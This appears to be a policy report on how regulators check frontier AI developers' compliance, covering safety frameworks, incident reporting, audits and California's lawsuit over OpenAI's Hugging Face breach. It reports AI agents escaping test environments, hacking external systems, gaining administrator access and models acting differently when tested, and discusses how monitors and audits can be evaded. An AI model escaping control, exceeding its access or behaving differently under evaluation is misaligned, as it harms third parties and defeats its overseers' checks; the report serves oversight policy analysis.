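The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence because most test complaints were misrouted and job seekers usually can't tell whether the law covers a tool. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.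 Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

Enforcement could become stricter. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to assume they are safe because there has been little enforcement so far. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, as well as a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the food delivery company DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. The case did not involve hiring software, but it shows that the department can pursue a large company.

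### Clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor normally has 12 months from the primary completion date, which *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* describes as the day researchers have the final data for the trial's main outcome. The government can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late. Sponsors must also register their trials, so the registry has most of the information needed to work out which trials the law covers and when their results are due.

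Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre used this information in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in the *Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded the registry's records every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due:

| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 41% |
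| Results submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. But compliance had stopped improving by the middle of 2018, so sponsors weren't just adjusting to a new rule.

Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, although companies had more money at stake in the results. An industry sponsor's odds of complying were about three times those of a sponsor outside industry and the federal government. The number of trials a sponsor ran mattered even more, with odds about 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. For example, if 20% of small sponsors complied (odds of one to four), odds 12 times as high would be three to one, or 75% of large sponsors.

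This is probably because large companies have staff to file these reports, while a professor running a single trial may not know the rules or have anyone to help. If sponsors had been late mainly to hide bad results, industry would probably have done worse. But the comparison doesn't rule out that some sponsors hid results, and companies may also fear the regulator more because they need it to approve their products.

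The government rarely used its powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and fined nobody. Its preliminary notices, which are less formal, seem to have worked well. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross reported in *JAMA* in 2021 that the FDA had sent 58 of them since 2013, and that sponsors of more than 90% of the trials concerned then submitted their results. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might have responded less readily.

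Even researchers funded by the government continued to miss deadlines. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results had been due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had submitted results late for 12 of them and not at all for 25.

Even with a good registry, a missing result may be lawful. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 completed trials had no results on the registry in October 2020, but US law clearly required results for only four of them. The true number was probably higher, because the data didn't yet reflect a federal court's February 2020 ruling that the law also applied to older trials.

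Sponsors may also publish their findings in a journal but not in the trial registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results in the registry for 46% of them and published journal articles for 69%. Some of the missing registry entries were therefore failures to file rather than attempts to keep results secret. Similarly, an AI developer might describe a test in a blog post but leave it out of the report that the law requires.

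### The record of six frontier developers

California's SB 53 has no registry like the one for clinical trials. Developers publish their frameworks and model reports on their own websites, and an outsider can't tell whether a company owed a report without knowing whether it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used, so CSIS could only infer which of them the American thresholds covered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing it.

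All six of the largest Western developers had published some kind of safety framework before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026:

| Developer | Position on the rules | Framework published before 2026, and main risks | EU Code of Practice | Example of a disputed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025: cyber; CBRN weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Signed in full | Binding safeguards for each risk tier |
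| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead of its own rules | Preparedness Framework, April 2025: cyber; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Signed in full | Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Objected to SB 1047 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025: CBRN weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Signed in full | A new assessment of Deep Think |
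| Microsoft | Not a leading opponent of either California bill | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025: CBRN weapons; cyber; autonomy | Signed in full | – |
| xAI | Elon Musk backed SB 1047; xAI sued over other state AI laws | Risk Management Framework, August 2025: biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Signed the safety chapter only | Safeguards for a model above its dishonesty limit |
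| Meta | Objected to SB 1047 | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025: cyber; chemical and biological weapons | Declined | – |

The omissions in the last column are critics' allegations, and some involve promises that SB 53 doesn't clearly enforce. The dispute over xAI's model, for example, dates from 2025, before the law applied. The table leaves out the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers must send to California, because outsiders can't see whether they arrived on time.

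OpenAI's record between January and May 2026 is the hardest to judge, because it published its official framework under California's SB 53 only in May. Until then, the document most likely to count as its framework was the Preparedness Framework from April 2025. SB 53 allows a company to rely on an existing document, and OpenAI seems to have treated this one as binding, since it answered the Midas Project's February complaint by defending its reading of the document's wording.

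OpenAI was therefore late only if its older framework failed to cover one of SB 53's ten topics. One of those topics is how the company would respond to a safety incident, which the framework covers in much less detail than dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The attorney general would have to compare the framework with the statute topic by topic to decide whether OpenAI violated the law. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by publishing a short supplement in December, as Anthropic did with its separate compliance document.

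Before any law applied, developers were often late in publishing safety documents. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that first release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. These were lapses in voluntary practice, so they aren't evidence about compliance with SB 53. But Google and OpenAI both argued about whether a release required documentation, much as New York employers argued about whether a tool was covered.

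### Whether opponents complied worse

Anthropic, the clearest supporter of SB 53, has a better compliance record than OpenAI, the law's best-known sceptic. Anthropic had a document written for the law before the deadline, while OpenAI's came in May. The Midas Project has also filed two complaints against OpenAI. This difference may not mean that companies that oppose a rule comply with it less.

The other companies don't fit this pattern well. Meta rejected the EU Code but had published a framework almost a year before California required one. Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, yet xAI later missed its own deadline for a voluntary framework. xAI has also opposed state rules over their content. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a court suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI Act at the joint request of xAI, the Justice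 Department and Colorado's attorney general, less than three weeks after xAI sued. xAI therefore never had to decide whether to comply with the Act.

Six companies are also too few for a statistical test. Suppose one company supported a law, five opposed it, and only the supporter met the deadline. If support had no bearing on punctuality, the one punctual company would still be the supporter one time in six. With three supporters and three opponents, a perfect split would happen by chance one time in 20, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the real record is much less clear-cut than either example.

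Even a clear link between opposition and poor compliance wouldn't show that the first caused the second. A company that already does what a bill requires has little reason to fight it, so existing practice could explain both why it supported the bill and why it later complied on time. Anthropic, for example, said that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed. OpenAI also has more chances to make mistakes because it releases many models, and its many critics may notice them. If a company has a 5% chance of a reporting mistake at each release, it has a 19% chance of at least one mistake in four releases and a 46% chance in 12.

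Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Meta's early framework shows that a company can resist one regulator and still publish what another later requires. xAI's late framework shows that an owner's support for regulation doesn't guarantee that the company will publish on time. Researchers could learn more by following each company over time, for example by recording how many days passed between each model's release and its safety report before and after January 2026. They would need dated copies of the web pages, because a company can easily replace an old version, as New York's employers did.

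New York State's disclosure statement, due from 1 January 2027, will allow a clearer comparison of companies' compliance. It is a single filing with a single due date, and it requires hardly any judgment about how dangerous a model is. If a company that opposed the law files late while its competitors file on time, the difficulty of safety testing is unlikely to explain the delay.

### Why companies are late

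A company may be late because it can't do what the law requires. Employers in New York often rent their software from vendors, which hold the data that auditors need. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing this data and that non-disclosure agreements were another obstacle. Small trial sponsors may similarly have lacked staff and expertise. A large AI developer can't plausibly claim to be unable to write a framework or fill in a form. It may have a better excuse for a test that nobody knows how to do well, such as OpenAI's missing test for long-range autonomy.

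Unclear rules also delay compliance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city also changed a required measure from the average to the median partway through, which one auditor said caused delays and extra work. Under SB 53, a developer might reasonably be unsure whether an updated model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. If unclear wording is the problem, several companies should have trouble with the same provision, and their compliance should improve once the regulator explains it. A company has a weaker excuse if it finds the wording unclear only when a report would delay a launch.

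Sometimes a company can comply and knows it should, but puts other work first. The FDA's preliminary notices are good evidence of this, because most sponsors couldn't have produced results soon after a letter if they had lacked the data or the skill. Some auditors in Groves and colleagues' study similarly found that clients first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. Low priority could explain why a system card appears three weeks after a model, if the company had finished the tests but assigned nobody to write them up. This is probably the easiest cause to fix, since sending a reminder takes a regulator almost no effort.

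Strategic delay is harder to prove, because a company that delays on purpose will usually offer one of the other explanations. The best evidence is a link between what a report contains and when it appears. The New York employers that paid for audits and then withheld them could clearly have published, and they had a legal reason not to. Researchers could check whether AI developers release reports with alarming results later than reassuring ones, or whether a company publishes quickly except when a competitor is about to launch. A few late reports wouldn't prove strategic delay. Internal emails might, but an outsider would need a whistleblower or a court order to get them.

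## How regulators check what developers report

A frontier developer usually designs its own safety tests, runs them on a model that only it can fully inspect, keeps the results and writes the report. If a system card states that a model stayed below the developer's threshold for biological risk, a regulator can't tell from this how long the testers tried, whether customers later received the same version, or whether an earlier run gave a worse score. Outside testers often know little more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

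To check what a developer reports, a regulator can question the developer, require it to report incidents, listen to its employees and critics, run its own tests on the model, or rely on an auditor. Some of these methods depend much more on the developer's honesty than others.

### Europe's first formal questions

Regulators can use a request for information to obtain material that the public never sees, such as security plans or contracts with outside testers. A request also makes lying riskier, because the European Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. But the developer still writes the answer, and the regulator has to know what to ask.

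The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of these models in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He reports that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. The press had covered the requests by 26 August, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

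According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's requests asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. The Commission did not name those developers. It asked them how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A developer that received no request had therefore not necessarily satisfied the AI Office.

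*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it had judged insufficient.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists about the questions in Lisbon a few days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said companies had answered the first requests and the office was still analysing the replies. The new questions asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their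 safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The Commission can't fix this by asking developers more questions, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

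Virkkunen also told the journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This goes further than Article 55, since only the optional Code of Practice requires outside evaluators. She may have been simplifying, or the Commission may intend to treat outside testing as part of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. If the Commission does intend this, Meta could face the requirement even though it refused to sign the Code.

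It is too early to say how much the requests have achieved. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the Act had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, The New Indian Express).

### Incident reports

Regulators can use incident reports to check a system card, because the reports describe what a model did outside the conditions its developer had planned. For example, if a developer reports that its test environments are secure and a model breaks out of one a month later, the regulator can start by examining the security claim.

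The European record so far is mixed. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that summer's hacking incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But OpenAI filed no report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. It also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

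Neither omission is clearly a violation. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it doesn't specify exactly how serious an incident must be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the phrase narrowly, since the one attack it reported, on Hugging Face, was the worst of those known. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

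Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say it does not. The Commission says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The answer matters because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google also disclosed such an incident, in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems.

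In California and New York, the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it or has reason to believe it occurred. A developer that barely monitors its models will discover and report fewer incidents, and so look safer than a careful competitor. Outsiders revealed the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened. Regulators should therefore ask how a developer looks for incidents as well as how many it has found.

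Incidents that come to light in other ways can help a regulator estimate how many it is missing. Suppose developers report 10 incidents in a year, journalists and security researchers independently find 6, and 3 incidents are on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported about half of all incidents, the true total is about 20:

10 × 6 ÷ 3 = 20

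Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, which is unlikely here because a spectacular attack is more likely than a minor one to appear on both. So the real total would probably be higher than 20.

### Employees and outside critics

Employees can reveal things that no published document contains, for instance that a manager cancelled a test after early results looked bad. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees had revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the federal securities regulator 7%. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

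Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where American law lets whistleblowers collect part of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. None of the state frontier AI laws offers such a reward. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel and can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But confidentiality may not protect an employee who reports a cancelled test if only a team of five knew about it.

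Outside critics work mainly from public documents. The Midas Project found its case about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing OpenAI's framework with the model's system card, and OpenAI itself had published the note calling the framework ambiguous. Critics can therefore find possible violations more easily when a company discloses more.

A regulator that waits for critics and complaints will also miss whatever outsiders can't see, as New York City's department did with its hiring law. The RubyGems case was unusual because the agents had acted on someone else's system, where outsiders could investigate. Outsiders have no similar evidence to examine if a developer skips a test internally.

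### Tests by the regulator

A regulator that runs its own tests on a model does not have to trust the developer's score. These tests can also make models safer. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers then fixed before launch.

The European Commission can order access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, for how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help. A scientific panel of outside experts can also prompt an evaluation. If a simple majority of its members approve an alert about a model, the Commission can request documents and test the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission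 convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. According to estimates CSIS cited in May, about 18 models were above the EU's threshold, which would leave roughly two safety employees for each model. The Commission announced 38 more staff at the end of July, although AFP later put the office's total at about 125.

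Regulators can also lack access to a model for reasons outside the developer's control. AFP reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official said this could happen again. If developers release new models every few months, a test that starts that late may cover a model that customers have already stopped using.

### Cars that recognised a test

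Even a regulator with good access can be misled if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years this way. Regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, using a standard pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and a steering wheel that hardly moved, then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

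Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, generally complied. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the study, had expected American diesels to be clean. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

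To catch Volkswagen, regulators needed measurements from normal use that they could compare with the laboratory results, because running the laboratory test more often would not have worked. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. A developer could create a gap between test results and normal use, deliberately or by accident, by giving testers a version with stricter filters than customers get.

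For an AI model, the equivalent of a road test would be to compare a sample of its real activity, such as records of what its agents did for customers, with its behaviour in the evaluation. Testers could also check that the model they received is the one on sale. Customer records contain private information, so regulators would need rules on who could read them.

### What a serious audit needs

A third-party audit could combine several of these checks. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

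Auditors first need enough access. They need a version of the model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it could become if those safeguards failed. To check whether a company followed its own release rules, they need records of the decision and interviews with the people who made it. A developer can protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on computers it monitors. The paper recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer.

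Auditors should also examine systems other than the company's best-known product. A chatbot might pass every test while the company's staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could have been accurate and still missed the danger.

Because audits differ in depth, the paper proposes four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much they can rely on a result:

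| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate deception | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, testing logs, safety records and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
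| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They consider the third very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even if the actual costs were several times higher, they would be small for a large developer, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

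At the first two levels, auditors mostly assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them, so a first-level audit would have been of little use against a company like Volkswagen.

An auditor also has to be independent. The paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that everyone else involved disclose theirs, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. To stay within 10%, an audit firm would need at least ten clients paying equal fees. There are only about six leading Western developers, so a firm that specialised in them could not meet that standard, and the paper accepts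 that AI may need a higher limit.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would be in greater demand if audits became compulsory. Their concern about who pays the auditor is more convincing because stricter rules on payment would restrict organisations like their own.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

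The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technicians returned unannounced to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
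- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

The remaining factories kept the old system. The researchers had technicians measure pollution there too, so they could check auditors' reports against the technicians' measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when in fact 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing plausible figures. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

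The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28%, compared with factories under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect. A companion experiment on inspections suggests that the quality of checking matters more than the quantity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, reports that doubling government inspections in Gujarat had little effect on pollution, largely because the extra visits went to ordinary factories. Inspectors who chose for themselves tended to visit the worst polluters.

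Any AI audit that the developer arranges and pays for would have the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. A central fund would be easy to set up. If six developers each contributed $1 million a year, it could pay for six audits at roughly the second level of assurance. Repeating a fifth of the work with a different team would add about $1.2 million. Random assignment would be harder with few qualified auditors, and a developer might reasonably object to giving its secrets to a firm it could not vet. A regulator could address that objection by choosing at random from a list of auditors it had already approved as secure.

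Repeat measurements carry over least well to AI. Smoke contains a definite amount of particles, so a technician who measures it again can show that an auditor's figure was wrong. But if a second team gets a dangerous answer from an AI model where the first team failed, the first team may have been dishonest, or the second may have been more skilful. Repeat checks could still show whether the first team ran the tests it described, used the right version of the model, and got the scores it reported.

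### The new audit schemes

American states adopted several different ways of checking developers in 2026, and developers offered one of their own:

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Compulsory for developers? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Yes, every year | From 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors registered with the state | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | Auditors must register to work from 2029 |
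| California SB 813 | Organisations with a state credential | AI risks, using methods the organisation must justify to the state | No | Application rules due by 1 May 2027 |
| New York's evaluation centre | Researchers at a public university | Models' safety and security, and developers' frameworks | Developers must file frameworks | Announced in January 2026, launched in November |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working inside the company | Depends on the agreement with the developer | No | Pledged in September 2026 |

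Illinois is the only one of these states that requires audits. Its auditors could discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised, but they don't have to test a model themselves, so an audit could meet the law and still fall short of even the first level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. The developer also arranges its own audit, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The ban on a financial interest in the developer rules out an auditor who owns its shares, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired also has a reason to go easy on it.

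California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. According to a summary of the two laws on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would let a later investigator see what an auditor knew. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

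The incentive to hire one of these auditors is legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, SB 813 makes the fact that the developer had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How much protection this gives depends on how courts interpret it. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $5 million. If an audit reduced that cost by a tenth, it would save $500,000, enough to pay for an audit at the first level but not the second. Companies that expect to pass also tend to be the ones that volunteer, so voluntary audits may reveal the least about the developers that most need checking.

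Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after signing the laws. In it, he brought forward some of the laws' deadlines and asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on four stronger measures: placing verification organisations inside frontier developers, having those organisations check developers' frameworks and risk assessments, creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and extending incident reports to cover any loss of control over a model. The last measure would make it harder for a developer to leave out an incident like RubyGems.

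New York has chosen a public institution, the new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital, so it doesn't have to win contracts from the companies it evaluates. Its independence will partly depend on who the donors are. The center can test any public model as a customer would, but it will need the developer's cooperation, or the legal power to compel it, to examine unreleased versions or remove a model's safeguards.

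In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike an annual auditor, embedded evaluators could watch decisions as they happened, and they might notice a cancelled test that never appeared in any report. But the pledges are voluntary, and evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's point of view.

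The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. They work for the government, and the plant's owner can't dismiss them or stop them from reporting a problem. An evaluator invited by an AI company may have neither protection. If evaluators witness a serious failure but their agreement bars them from speaking to regulators, the government would hear about it only if the developer chose to report it.

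## What happens when a developer is accused of breaking the rules

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, but Bonta's two claims rest on general laws that apply to every business in the state. The European Commission, which has stronger powers over AI developers, was still asking questions.

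### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By early August, a coalition of state attorneys general had called on the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general also wanted protection for employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. Such an appeal has no legal force, but it serves as a warning that lawsuits may follow.

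In October 2025, Bonta had allowed OpenAI to restructure its business in return for concessions, including promises to prioritise safety and stay in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The binding agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September 2026. He said that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

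At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links the subpoena to the Hugging Face attack and to incidents involving OpenAI's models generally. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

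The state sued less than seven weeks later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated constructively. It is hard to judge who is right without seeing the correspondence, but OpenAI did admit to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The incidents may not all have been cyberattacks, since losing control of an agent can mean something less serious.

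The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known types of weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state says the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

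NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission supports the accusation of poor monitoring more than the accusation of deception, which depends on exactly what OpenAI promised and what it knew at the time.

Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have indeed disclosed similar incidents, in which their models got into systems they should not have entered. Those incidents make the choice of defendant look less fair, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI overlooked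 weeks of warning signs.

### Why the state relied on general law

Bonta did not bring a separate claim for a breach of SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its Civil Code section on public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also describes two claims, one under each law.

SB 53 could still support the first claim. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a practice that breaks another statute can count as unlawful. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The list of claims alone doesn't show whether the state will rely on SB 53 this way, and the state could also seek to add a separate SB 53 claim later.

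The laws offer the state different things:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A missing document or report, a materially misleading statement, or a broken framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Harm or danger to a community or a considerable number of people |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | None |
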